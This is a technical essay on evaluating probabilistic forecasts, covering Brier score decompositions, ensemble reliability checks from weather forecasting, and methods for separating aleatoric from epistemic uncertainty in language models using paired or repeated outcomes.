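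The Brier score is 0.25 however the coins land, so chance affects only how that loss is divided among the terms. Over many repetitions of the ten-toss test, the calibration loss averages 0.025 instead of 0, and the outcome variance averages 0.225 instead of 0.25. Ferro and Fricker (2012) show in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* that the standard method generally overestimates calibration loss and underestimates outcome variance, and that it can either overestimate or underestimate resolution.

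The natural remedy is to estimate how much of each bin's squared gap is due to chance and subtract it. For a bin with n cases and an observed frequency of o, that estimate is o(1 − o)/(n − 1). In the coin example it averages 0.025, which equals the excess. The formula fails for a bin with a single case, because one outcome can't show how much outcomes vary. Ferro and Fricker show that no decomposition can remove the bias completely, and propose one with smaller biases.

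*Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that the standard decomposition is also too optimistic about the score that recalibration could reach, since some of the apparent improvement comes from fitting noise. The 0.200 for the ECMWF ensemble is therefore probably too low. CORP has the same problem because it fits isotonic regression to the same outcomes used to compute the score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* suggests more than 1,000 cases for isotonic regression, but Niamey had only 86.

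Dimitriadis and colleagues add consistency bands to their reliability diagrams. For small and medium samples, they assume that the stated probabilities are right, simulate outcomes from them many times and redraw the curve each time. The bands contain 90% of the simulated curves at each stated probability. A curve inside them gives little reason to suspect miscalibration. The calculation treats cases as independent, but twenty questions about one election provide much less evidence than twenty unrelated ones.

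### Does an ensemble's spread match its error?

Weather services run a forecasting model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The set of runs is an ensemble, and each run is a member. If the ensemble is reliable, the real weather should behave like one more member. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, give the resulting relationship:

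expected squared error of the ensemble mean = ((n + 1) / n) × average variance among the members

Here n is the number of members, and each variance is calculated with a divisor of n − 1. The extra factor arises because the average of a limited number of members is slightly off. With ten members and an average variance of 4 square degrees, the squared error should average 4.4. A larger error usually means the members agree too closely, though a constant bias, such as forecasts that are always two degrees too warm, also increases the error.

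*Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) applies this check to AI weather models by dividing the ensemble's spread by its error, with a correction for ensemble size. A ratio below 1 suggests too little spread.

The check applies to averages over many forecasts. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, point out that even a perfect ensemble need not show a high correlation between spread and error from one forecast to the next. On a day with a wide spread, the real weather may still land near the middle of the ensemble. They expect spread to be most useful as a guide to the likely error when it is unusually large or small.

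Passing the check doesn't prove that an ensemble is reliable either. Dirkson and Buehner show that two faults can cancel. Suppose the standard deviation of temperatures over the years is 1.2 in a model but 1 in reality, and the model's members correlate at 0.57 with one another but at only 0.50 with reality. In a very large ensemble, the spread and the squared error are then both 0.62, so the ensemble passes even though it exaggerates both how much the weather varies and how predictable it is.

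Another common check, the rank histogram, can miss the same faults. It counts how often the truth falls below all ensemble members, between the lowest and second lowest, and so on. Dirkson and Buehner recommend comparing the mean, the long-run variance and the correlations separately, and they warn that tuning an ensemble to pass the usual checks can make its forecasts worse.

Ensemble size also affects calibration. If an event has a 50% chance and each member of a ten-member ensemble has a 50% chance of predicting it, seven members will sometimes predict it, giving a forecast of 70% for an event that still happens half the time. Dirkson and Buehner note that small ensembles can look overconfident for this reason, especially when predictability is low. A language model can too, if its confidence is calculated from agreement among ten sampled answers. In the 50% case, the sampling adds 0.025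 to the expected Brier score even if the model's underlying distribution is exactly right.

### Perfect-model tests and the signal-to-noise paradox

Weather forecasters estimate how predictable the weather could be by treating one ensemble member as the truth and measuring how well the other members predict it. They repeat the test with different members as the truth. The model describes this artificial truth perfectly, so any error comes from the chaotic growth of small differences in the starting conditions. The estimate applies to real weather only if the real world is as predictable as the model's world.

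Over the North Atlantic it may be more predictable. In the signal-to-noise paradox, the average of an ensemble correlates better with the real climate than with the ensemble's own members. Weisheimer, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *The Signal-to-Noise Paradox in Climate Forecasts*, describe the usual measure, the ratio of predictable components:

ratio = correlation of the ensemble mean with observations / √(variance of the ensemble mean / total variance of the members)

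Suppose the ensemble mean accounts for only 4% of the members' total year-to-year variance. A perfect-model test then gives a correlation of 0.2, the square root of 0.04, which implies that 96% of the variance is noise. If the ensemble mean correlates at 0.6 with real winters, the ratio of the real correlation to the perfect-model one is 3. The forecasts explain 36% of the real variance, so at most 64% of it can be noise.

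Smith (2020), in workshop slides that cite Scaife and Smith's *A signal-to-noise paradox in climate science* (2018), warns that model ensembles do not give an upper limit on predictability in this case, and that estimates of unpredictable variability over the coming decades may be too large. Smith, Scaife and Eade, in *North Atlantic climate far more predictable than models imply* (2020), raise the possibility that chaos makes much of the uncertainty in climate projections irreducible, but they found more predictability than the models suggest.

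The evidence is mixed, however. Weisheimer and colleagues report that most but not all seasonal forecasting systems in one comparison had a ratio above 1 for the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure pattern that shapes European winters. The paradox was absent in the early and middle twentieth century, and a few extreme winters account for much of the later effect. The ratio is also easy to misjudge when the model's signal is weak and the records are short. *The Signal-to-Noise Paradox for Interannual Surface Atmospheric Temperature Predictions* shows that the paradox should be expected when a model's signal is too weak relative to its noise, and treats it as a sign of unreliable predictions. Researchers have not settled why the signal is too weak. Suggested causes include weak links between tropical and northern weather and a model grid that is too coarse.

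Researchers run into the same problem if they use the variability of a language model's answers to measure inherent randomness. If a model has not learned whether "kichwa" means head or tail, it may give each answer in half its samples. Treating one sample as the truth and predicting it from the others would then suggest a 50–50 outcome, although the question has a fixed answer. This method can also underestimate randomness, as with the model that predicts heads for a fair coin in every sample.

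### When the observations are wrong

Thermometers and rain gauges have errors too, so a forecast can look bad because the observation was wrong. In the spread check, Dirkson and Buehner subtract the variance of the observation error from the measured squared error. If that variance is 1 square degree, the ten-member ensemble above should have a squared error of 5.4 against the observations and 4.4 against the truth. Without the correction, the ensemble would wrongly appear to have too little spread.

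For yes-or-no outcomes, random errors pull the observed frequencies toward 50%. Suppose 5% of the labels in a test are flipped. Of the answers that a calibrated model gives 90%, the labels will mark only 86% as correct (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05), so the model looks overconfident by 4 points. If the error rate e is known, a researcher can recover the true frequency:

true frequency = (observed frequency − e) / (1 − 2e)

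which gives (0.86 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 0.90.

Both corrections require errors that are independent of the forecast. Meteorologists know that this requirement isn't met when they check a forecast against a weather estimate that the same forecasting system helped produce, since mistakes shared by the two go unnoticed. Using one language model to mark a similar model's answers has the same weakness.

### What carries over to language models

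Murphy's decomposition applies to language models without change, since it requires only probabilities and outcomes. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, uses it throughout to compare ways of organizing several language models into a team. The bias in small samples and the remedies for it also apply.

The base rate is a bigger problem. Bröcker observes that weather services issue forecasts for long periods under more or less stationary conditions, so they can build large archives. Rain at one weather station in July has a meaningful long-run frequency, but the proportion of "yes" answers in a set of forecasting questions depends on who wrote the questions.

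Suppose each question in a set has a 10% chance of "yes" and a model always predicts 10%. Its Brier score and the outcome variance are both 0.09, so its skill is zero. If half of the questions are reworded to ask whether the event will fail to happen, the model predicts 90% for those and its Brier score remains 0.09. But the base rate is now 50%, so the outcome variance is 0.25 and the skill is 0.64. Rewording the questions has raised the model's skill from zero to that of the perfect forecaster in world A.

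When the outcome is "this answer is correct", the base rate is the model's own accuracy. On the same trivia test, a model that gets 90% of the questions right has an outcome variance of 0.09, and one that gets 50% right has a variance of 0.25. Outcome variance is supposed to be the same for every forecaster, so skill scores calculated this way are not comparable between models.

One alternative is to compare forecasters on the same events. *Foresight Arena* uses the market price as its reference. If an agent says 80%, the market price implies 60% and the event happens, the agent's Brier score is 0.04 and the market's is 0.16, so the agent gains 0.12. Averaged over many markets, this advantage is the sum of the agent's extra resolution and its lower calibration loss, because the outcome variance is the same for both and cancels. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* similarly compares pairs of models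 only on markets where both made a forecast. If the two forecasters have the same information, the irreducible loss also cancels on average. The comparison therefore shows which one did better but not how close either came to the best achievable score.

Language models also face many kinds of questions. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* says the usual decompositions cannot handle a mix of yes-or-no questions, questions with several options and ones whose options have a natural order, and it develops modified versions. Even among yes-or-no questions, pooling topics can hide grouping loss. A researcher can analyze each topic separately, as long as the groups do not depend on the outcomes (sorting by outcome creates the "forecaster's dilemma"). But smaller groups bring back the small-sample bias, and many questions, such as who will win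 a particular election, never repeat.

The ensemble formula carries over only when the samples are possible outcomes, as weather runs are. Suppose five copies of a language model each state a 50% chance for a coin toss. Their spread is zero and their expected squared error is 0.25, yet nothing is wrong with them. For stated probabilities, a different identity holds:

average Brier score of the members = Brier score of their mean + variance among the members

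The spread is therefore the loss that averaging removes. It captures part of the members' ignorance but misses any mistake that they all share.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) studies this kind of spread because it is directly connected to epistemic loss. It finds that disagreement among separately trained models reflects a growing share of their ignorance as the models get larger. Ensembles that use less compute, whose members share much of their training or differ only in small added components, show significantly less spread. The main limitation, which weather forecasters would recognize, is that the share depends on the irreducible loss of natural text, which is itself uncertain.

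## Is randomness a property of the question or of what the model is shown?

Nobody can improve on a 50% forecast for a fair coin given the context a chatbot normally gets, but Yang and colleagues go too far in extending this to any additional context. Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004) describes a mechanical flipper that Harvard engineers built for the statistician Persi Diaconis. When the machine launched a coin in exactly the same way each time, the coin landed the same way too. The randomness in an ordinary toss comes from people, who vary the height and speed of each throw.

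In 350,757 recorded tosses, coins landed on the side they started on 50.8% of the time. Someone who sees the starting side can therefore lower the expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.24994, and someone who measured the throw precisely enough could bring it close to zero.

Critics of the distinction conclude that "irreducible" always means irreducible given some information. For example, the question "Who won last night's match?" has a settled answer, but a language model without web search can only estimate the teams' chances, while a model with search can read the result.

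### Splitting the irreducible loss

The irreducible loss can itself be split in two. Let X be the information the model received, as before, and let Z be a richer body of information that includes all of X. Write Π for the probability of the outcome given Z. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that

E[Q(1 − Q)] = E[(Q − Π)²] + E[Π(1 − Π)]

Substituting this into the three-part identity for the Brier score gives a four-part one:

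E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[(Q − Π)²] + E[Π(1 − Π)]

The first two terms are still calibration loss and grouping loss. The third is the loss that the richer information could remove, and the fourth is the loss that would remain. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado describe Z as the state of the world and Π as the objective chance, but the algebra works for any Z that includes X, such as X plus a page of search results.

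Suppose a model's prompt names only the two teams in each football match, and the model always states an 80% chance of a home win. Half of the visiting teams are weak, and the home side beats them 70% of the time. The other half are as strong as the home side, which beats them 50% of the time. A web search would show whether the home side's best striker is playing, which happens in half of the matches of each type. The chance of a home win is 20 percentage points above these averages if the striker plays and 20 below if not.

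| Visitors | Striker | S | C | Q | Π | (S − C)² | (C − Q)² | (Q − Π)² | Π(1 − Π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Plays | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Weak | Absent | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Equal | Plays | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Equal | Absent | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
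| Average | | | | | | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

The Brier score is 0.28. Recalibration could remove 0.04 of it, better use of the team names another 0.01, and knowing the news about the striker another 0.04. The other 0.19 would remain even for someone who had both the names and the news.

Now suppose the prompt includes the news, but the model doesn't use it and still forecasts 80% every time. The best forecast given the prompt is now Π, so the irreducible loss falls from 0.23 to 0.19 and the grouping loss rises from 0.01 to 0.05. The model's total ignorance rises from 0.05 to 0.09, although its forecasts, the outcomes and the score are unchanged. Giving a model a search tool can therefore raise its measured ignorance, because it could have used more information. Researchers comparing the ignorance of models with and without search have to judge both against the same information.

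More information reduces the irreducible loss on average, but it can raise the loss for a single match. When the visitors are weak, learning that the striker is absent lowers the chance of a home win from 70% to 50%, which raises the irreducible loss for that match from 0.21 to 0.25.

If Z determines the outcome, Π is always 0 or 1 and the fourth term is zero. Whether such a Z exists is a question for physics. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that a die roll is random only relative to a model that ignores microscopic detail, but that some physical theories include irreducible randomness. Both kinds of randomness behave the same way in a decomposition.

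### Definitions that contradict one another

Researchers also disagree about what the two terms mean. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) list seven schools of thought in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*. Their longer list in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts) adds two approaches that sort uncertainty by its source or by the task.

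One of their examples is a learner that has ruled out every possibility except that the outcome always happens or that it never does. This resembles a model that has narrowed the meaning of "kichwa" to either head or tail. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum here if it measures how strongly the remaining hypotheses disagree, but close to its minimum if it measures how many hypotheses still fit the data. Other researchers define it by how far a case lies from the training data, and the example doesn't include enough information to apply that definition.

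Aleatoric uncertainty has a similar problem, because researchers define it in different ways. If a developer fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, the poor fit will cause some error however much data the developer collects. Researchers who define aleatoric uncertainty as the error of the best model of the chosen type count this error as aleatoric. Others count only the variation in outcomes at each input, which excludes it. Kirchhof and colleagues warn that a developer who considers such an error irreducible may not try a better model.

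In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) attribute the confusion to using two words for too many quantities. Researchers have used "aleatoric" for the uncertainty a model would still have after training on unlimited data, the spread of outcomes in the training data, the spread in the test data, and an estimate computed from the current model. These quantities can differ widely. For example, a model with false assumptions can become certain about an outcome that varies.

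Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that a popular definition of epistemic uncertainty conflicts with the standard formula for it. The definition is the uncertainty that disappears with more training data. The formula is the mutual information between the outcome and what the learner does not know about how outcomes arise. In Young's counterexample, one hidden flip of a fair coin determines every label in one region of inputs, but all the training data come from a second region, where the labels don't depend on the flip. Under the formula, all the uncertainty about a label in the first region (0.69 nats) is epistemic. More training data from the second region would not reduce it, although a single example from the first region would remove it.

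As a rough analogy, a model trained only on English text can learn what "kichwa" means from one dictionary entry, but not from another billion English pages that never mention the word. Young therefore separates the advice to collect more data from the advice to collect different data. In practice, the boundary between them is gradual. If a small share of the training data comes from the missing region, the amount of data needed is inversely proportional to that share.

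### The engineers' answer

Engineers who assess the risk of earthquakes and structural failures faced this problem long before language models existed. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler thinks more data or a better model could reduce it, and aleatory if not. The label therefore describes the modeler's plans. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) likewise calls the distinction a decision about where to stop refining.

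The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, by a US expert panel on earthquake hazards, shows how much can depend on that decision. An analyst can model earthquakes in the eastern United States as random events spread over an area, or as events caused by particular faults whose number, location and stress are unknown. Since little is known about the faults, both models give about the same average hazard. But the second attributes much more of the uncertainty to ignorance, which changes the median hazard. Some engineers prefer to use the median for design decisions, so a building's required strength could depend on an essentially arbitrary choice of model.

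Some in these fields still consider the distinction useful. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, acknowledges in its guidance that the distinction is often somewhat arbitrary and depends on the model's purpose and the available information. It still recommends treating the distinction explicitly when asking experts for probabilities, citing 1996 work by Stephen Hora that bases the separation on conditional probabilities.

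### What fixing the information settles

Conditional probabilities also provide the main reply to the critics. Once a researcher states the information X and the population of cases, Q has a definite value, and so does Q(1 − Q). Someone who chooses different information may get a different value, but they are answering a different question. When additional measurements reduce aleatoric uncertainty, *JUCAL* (2026) describes this as a reformulation of the problem.

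Two of the contradictions above then disappear. The error from fitting a straight line to a curve is model ignorance, because Q depends on the information and not on the type of model. The learner with two remaining hypotheses is no longer a problem either, because epistemic loss is the distance between its stated probability and Q, however much its hypotheses differ.

Young's problem remains because Q does not indicate what kind of training would reduce the model's ignorance. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that a division into reducible and irreducible uncertainty is well defined if the researcher specifies a loss function, a learning method and a policy for gathering data. Calculating this division would require unlimited data, so they recommend estimating how much a realistic amount of data would help. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable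 LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that an available experiment could reduce, where an experiment can be as simple as asking the user a question.

A conversation makes the choice of information harder, because the information changes with every message. Kirchhof and colleagues note that one can call the uncertainty at a given moment irreducible, because the text so far is fixed, or reducible, because the chatbot could still ask a question. They doubt that the two categories help here, but accept that the terms remain useful, especially for choosing training data, if researchers define them each time. The designers of a calibration test can settle the matter by stating whether the model may ask questions or search before it answers.

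### Which action suits which uncertainty?

Two recommendations from Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense do not hold in general: to abstain when uncertainty is aleatoric, and to retrieve or train when it is epistemic.

Whether to abstain depends on the probability of being right and the penalty for being wrong. If a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, answering is worthwhile only above 75% confidence. This threshold is the same whether the doubt comes from ignorance or randomness. A model that can't look up a drug dose should decline to guess it, even though its uncertainty comes entirely from ignorance. But if asked for the chance that a coin lands heads, the model should say 50% rather than abstain, because that is the best possible forecast.

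Hüllermeier and Waegeman also note that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant to an agent that is forced to decide. The National Academies panel observes that a rational person would bet the same way on a coin before the toss as after it, while the result is still hidden. Jessica Hullman explains in *Calibration "resolves" epistemic uncertainty* that someone who acts only on a calibrated prediction can't do better than to treat it as the true probability.

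The source of uncertainty starts to matter when the model or its user can do something before the model answers. Retrieval can remove loss that is irreducible given the prompt, as with last night's match. Calling such uncertainty epistemic because a search would remove it makes the advice to search true by definition, so the advice doesn't help anyone decide when to search. The same goes for the warning in *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) that further data will not help when uncertainty is mainly aleatoric. In the football example, more matches described only by team names would not reduce the irreducible loss, but news about the striker would.

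A more useful test is what each action would change:

| Reason for the doubt | Example | Action that can help |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | "Who won the championship in 2024?" | Ask the user |
| Missing fact that someone has recorded | The meaning of "kichwa" | Look it up |
| Poor use of information in the prompt | Confusing minutes with hours | Check the work; train on relevant examples |
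| Stated probabilities that are consistently too high or low | Saying 80% when 60% come true | Recalibrate |
| Outcome still open given all obtainable information | A coin before an ordinary toss | State the probability |

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues measure the benefit of asking a clarifying question as the answer's current entropy minus its expected entropy after the user replies. Suppose "the championship" could equally well mean either of two leagues, and the model assigns probability 1 to the correct champion of each. The user's reply reduces the total uncertainty from 0.69 to zero. If the league is already clear but the model assigns equal probability to two teams, the total uncertainty is also 0.69, but asking which league the user meant doesn't reduce it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticize an earlier method for computing this same difference and labeling it aleatoric, although the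 method is meant to identify uncertainty that the user can remove.

Asking the user for clarification also has drawbacks. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that users may not know the missing detail and may lose interest if a chatbot asks too many questions. They also cite a test in which GPT-3.5, now a very old model, recognized ambiguous questions only 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

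Looking something up is worthwhile only if the result could change a decision. In the football example, someone who bets on the home side only when its chance of winning exceeds 75% would never bet if they knew only the team names. With news of the striker, they would bet on the quarter of matches where the chance is 90%. Someone who bets whenever the chance exceeds 20% gains nothing from the news, because they would bet on every match either way.

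The National Academies panel considers a facility whose estimated earthquake risk might later rise above a legal limit. Strengthening it after construction would be expensive, while a lower estimate would save little, so the builder has reason to be cautious now. That decision depends on how much of the uncertainty new research might resolve during the life of the project, not on how much an analyst currently labels epistemic.

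## Can the two be told apart from test results?

Suppose a model gave the home side a 50% chance in each of 10,000 football matches, and a researcher has the results. As in the earlier example, the matches come from either world A, where the home side's chance in each match is equally likely to be 90% or 10%, or world B, where it is always 50%. In both worlds, the results behave like 10,000 tosses of a fair coin. Any list of results is equally likely in both, so no calculation with the forecasts and results can show which world produced them.

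To make progress in telling the two apart, the researcher needs either a second outcome for the same match, or details about each match and an assumption about how those details relate to the chances of each outcome.

### The limit with one outcome per question

In world A, a researcher who knows which home sides are strong will find that they win 90% of the time. But a researcher who finds no such pattern may have checked the wrong details. Barber (2020) proved in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* that more data cannot resolve this uncertainty without an assumption. The proof concerns methods that use past cases, each with one yes-or-no outcome, to compute a 90% confidence interval for the true probability of a new case. The interval must contain that probability at least 90% of the time, whatever process generates the outcomes. If no two cases are exactly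 alike, every such interval must also contain the outcome itself, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time.

A third league, world C, shows why. Before the season, someone tossed a coin for every possible match and wrote the results on a hidden list, which the matches then follow. The true probability of a home win in any particular match is therefore 0 or 1, so an interval that works in world C has to contain the outcome. But the match results look exactly like those of world B, so the method has to give the same intervals there.

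For world B, Barber's formula implies that these 90% intervals have an average length of at least 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, however many matches the researcher has. A method that ignored the data could do as well by giving the full interval from 0 to 1 nine times out of ten and an empty interval the tenth time.

Exact repeats loosen this limit, as Lee and Barber (2021) showed in *Distribution-free inference for regression*. If n cases are drawn from M equally common inputs and M is much larger than n², hardly any input occurs twice and the intervals stay wide. When M is much smaller than n², the shortest possible intervals shrink in proportion to M^(1/4) / n^(1/2). For example, 10,000 cases drawn from a million inputs include about 50 pairs with the same input. About 99% of the inputs never occur, but the intervals can still be informative, because the guarantee is an average over all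 inputs and the repeated ones are a fair sample of them.

### Can a score reward honesty about ignorance?

Another idea is to have the model report its own ignorance. One forecaster might be sure that the chance of a home win is 50%, while another thinks it is either 90% or 10% and has no idea which. Proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities, but Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that no similar score rewards honest reports of uncertainty about the probability itself.

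The core of the argument is short. Let R be the forecaster's full report, and let L(R, 1) and L(R, 0) be its losses if the home side wins or doesn't. A forecaster whose possible probabilities average to m expects a loss of

m × L(R, 1) + (1 − m) × L(R, 0)

The formula depends on the forecaster's beliefs only through m. Both forecasters above have m = 0.5, so they expect the same loss from any given report, and the same report is best for both. Therefore, no score can make honest reporting the single best choice for both.

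The formal theorem is the stronger claim that, under certain conditions, honesty isn't even guaranteed to tie for best. As worded, this is too strong, because a Brier score calculated from the average of the report meets the first set of conditions, and an honest report always ties for best under it. But that score depends only on the report's average, so the forecaster has no reason to be honest about the rest.

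Several methods use single outcomes to train a network to report its ignorance. In one approach, the network reports a distribution over probabilities, and the ordinary loss is averaged over that distribution. For a fair coin, a report with all its weight on 50% has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. A report split evenly between 90% and 10% has a loss of 0.41, because its spread adds 0.16. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, proved that minimizing such a loss always leads to a report with all its weight on a single probability, whether the network was trained on ten tosses or 100,000.

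Other methods add a penalty for certainty, but then the size of the penalty determines the answer. In simulations, Bengs and colleagues measured the reported ignorance on a scale from 0 (certain of one probability) to 9.967 (every probability equally plausible). For a fair coin, the averages were:

| Weight of the penalty | After 10 tosses | After 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 1.58 |
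| 1 | 9.62 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 4.87 |

The same ten tosses can thus produce complete certainty or almost complete ignorance. Bengs and colleagues trace the problem to the data, because checking a report about Q would require observed values of Q, and a single outcome is a very poor substitute. They conclude that a learner can only quantify its ignorance by starting from a prior, an initial assumption about which probabilities are plausible, which will influence the result.

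### What a second outcome adds

Suppose that teams could play each match twice under the same conditions, with results Y₁ and Y₂ that are independent once the stated information is fixed. The chance of two home wins is then Q². Among cases with the same stated probability S, the covariance of the two results is

Cov(Y₁, Y₂ | S) = E[Q² | S] − C² = Var(Q | S)

because C is the average of Q in that group. The average of this variance over all the groups is the grouping loss. A researcher can therefore calculate the grouping loss without knowing Q for any single match:

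| | Two home wins | One home win | No home win | Pairs that agree | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 41% | 18% | 41% | 82% | 0.16 |
| World B | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 0 |

A hundred pairs would normally be enough to tell 82% from 50%. Small grouping losses are harder to detect. A loss of 0.01 raises the agreement only from 50% to 52%, and that difference is twice its standard error only with about 2,500 pairs.

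Pairs also measure a model's total ignorance when the model is not calibrated:

E[(Y₁ − S)(Y₂ − S)] = E[(Q − S)²]

The chance parts of the two errors are independent, so they cancel on average, whereas any mistake in S affects both errors. Lee and Barber use the same idea. For each repeated input, they take the squared gap between the average outcome and the predicted probability, then subtract the part due to chance. With two outcomes for each input, this equals (Y₁ − S)(Y₂ − S). The irreducible loss is half the proportion of pairs that disagree, which gives 0.09 in world A and 0.25 in world B.

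The two outcomes must share nothing beyond the stated information. In the earlier example, where the prompt names the teams but leaves out news about a striker, the grouping loss was 0.01. If the striker played in both matches of a pair or in neither, the covariance would be 0.05. The extra 0.04 comes from news that the model never received, but the calculation would count it as poor use of the prompt. Two annotators who work from the same misleading instructions cause a similar distortion.

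### Training a model on pairs of answers

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, based a training method on this covariance. They train a model to predict two independent answers to the same question and let it see the first while it predicts the second. Seeing the first answer doesn't help if the model can already predict the true probabilities from the question. Otherwise, a well-trained model will use the first answer to improve its prediction of the second, much as a student who doesn't know an answer can benefit from a neighbor's paper.

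In world A, the model starts at 50%. After one home win, the match is probably one of those with a 90% chance, so the prediction for the second result rises to 82%. In world B, it stays at 50%. Write p(y) for the probability that the model first gives to an answer y, and p(y | y) for the probability it gives to y after seeing y as the first answer. The estimated variance of the true probability is

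p(y) × [p(y | y) − p(y)]

which is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16 in world A and zero in world B.

Johnson and colleagues prove that if a model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, this variance equals the average squared distance between its stated probabilities and the true ones. They call this property second-order calibration. It also means that the true probability differs from the stated one by more than √(variance / 0.05) in at most 5% of cases. With a variance of 0.0005, at least 95% of the true probabilities are therefore within 10 percentage points of the stated ones. The bound is not useful when the variance is as large as in world A.

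For text, the ratio p(y) / p(y | y) is more useful, because any exact wording has a low probability. Suppose a model gives a sentence a 2% probability both before and after seeing it as the first answer. The ratio is 1, which suggests that the probability is low only because there are many good ways to answer. If the probability rises from 2% to 20%, the ratio is 0.1, and up to 90% of answers with that ratio could be ones the true source would never give.

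A test of this method used a small language model trained to make true statements about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number". Statements about later digits were rarer in training, so the model learned those digits less well. The proportion of false statements was usually slightly below the limit implied by the ratio. Filtering by the ratio also kept more answers, with fewer errors, than filtering by probability or by agreement among samples. But some ratios were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few malformed answers had ratios of about 10,000. Calibration over pairs of whole sentences is hard even on an artificial task like this.

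The method worked better on images. At least 50 people labeled each of the 10,000 small photographs in CIFAR-10H, so the proportion who chose each label gives a good estimate of Q. Johnson and colleagues trained networks on two randomly chosen labels per image and compared the estimated and actual squared error. They also made a harder version with more classes and scrambled pixels in the middle of each picture.

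| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume every image has one certain label | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Disagreement among eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pairs, standard network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pairs, network designed for better calibration | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

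The eight-network ensemble's error was almost three times as large on the harder version, but its members disagreed no more than before. The pair-trained networks' uncertainty estimates captured most or all of the increase in error, and their accuracy on the standard version was similar to the ensemble's.

Paired outcomes can also help a model that wasn't trained on them. For yes-or-no outcomes, Johnson and colleagues use a separate set of paired outcomes to rescale whatever variance a model reports, and obtain valid intervals for Q without assumptions about how outcomes arise. Barber's limit doesn't apply because it assumes one outcome per case.

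### Higher-order calibration

We can estimate the average and variance of the true probabilities from two outcomes per case, but not their full distribution. Suppose that in world D the home side is certain to win 32% of matches, certain not to win another 32%, and has an even chance in the remaining 36%. Pairs agree 82% of the time, just as in world A, and the irreducible Brier loss is again 0.09. But the best possible forecaster picks the wrong result 18% of the time in world D and only 10% in world A. Telling the two worlds apart takes four outcomes per match, which are all the same 65.6% of the time in world A and 68.5% in world D.

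*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to any number of outcomes. Its models predict a mixture, which is a set of possible true probabilities with a weight for each. A model is higher-order calibrated if, among all cases that receive the same mixture, the true probabilities occur in proportion to the mixture's weights. In world A, a model that can't tell the matches apart should predict "half at 90%, half at 10%", and in world B it should predict "all at 50%".

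If a model has this property, its estimate of inherent randomness is guaranteed to equal the true average over the cases that received the same prediction, however the outcomes arise. The guarantee doesn't apply to single cases. A model that can't distinguish the certain matches in world D from the toss-ups will give the same moderate estimate of randomness for both.

Nobody can observe the true probabilities directly, so Ahdritz and colleagues use k independent outcomes for each case and record the proportion that came out "yes". With k = 2, this proportion is 0, ½ or 1. They call a model kth-order calibrated if it correctly predicts how these proportions are distributed among cases given the same prediction. Ordinary calibration is first-order calibration (k = 1).

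A perfectly kth-order calibrated model can still miss the full distribution of true probabilities by up to

(number of possible outcomes) / (2√k)

For yes-or-no questions, this bound is 1/√k, where k is the number of outcomes per case. The measure adds the errors for "yes" and "no", so the average error in the probability of "yes" is at most half the bound. That is 25 percentage points with 4 outcomes per case and 5 points with 100. Halving the error takes four times as many outcomes.

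Measuring randomness alone can take far fewer outcomes per case. The average irreducible Brier loss, the mean of Q(1 − Q), depends only on the averages of Q and Q², so two outcomes per case are enough to estimate it. For the log score, the irreducible loss is the average entropy of Q, which depends on more than those two averages, so an accurate estimate needs more outcomes per case.

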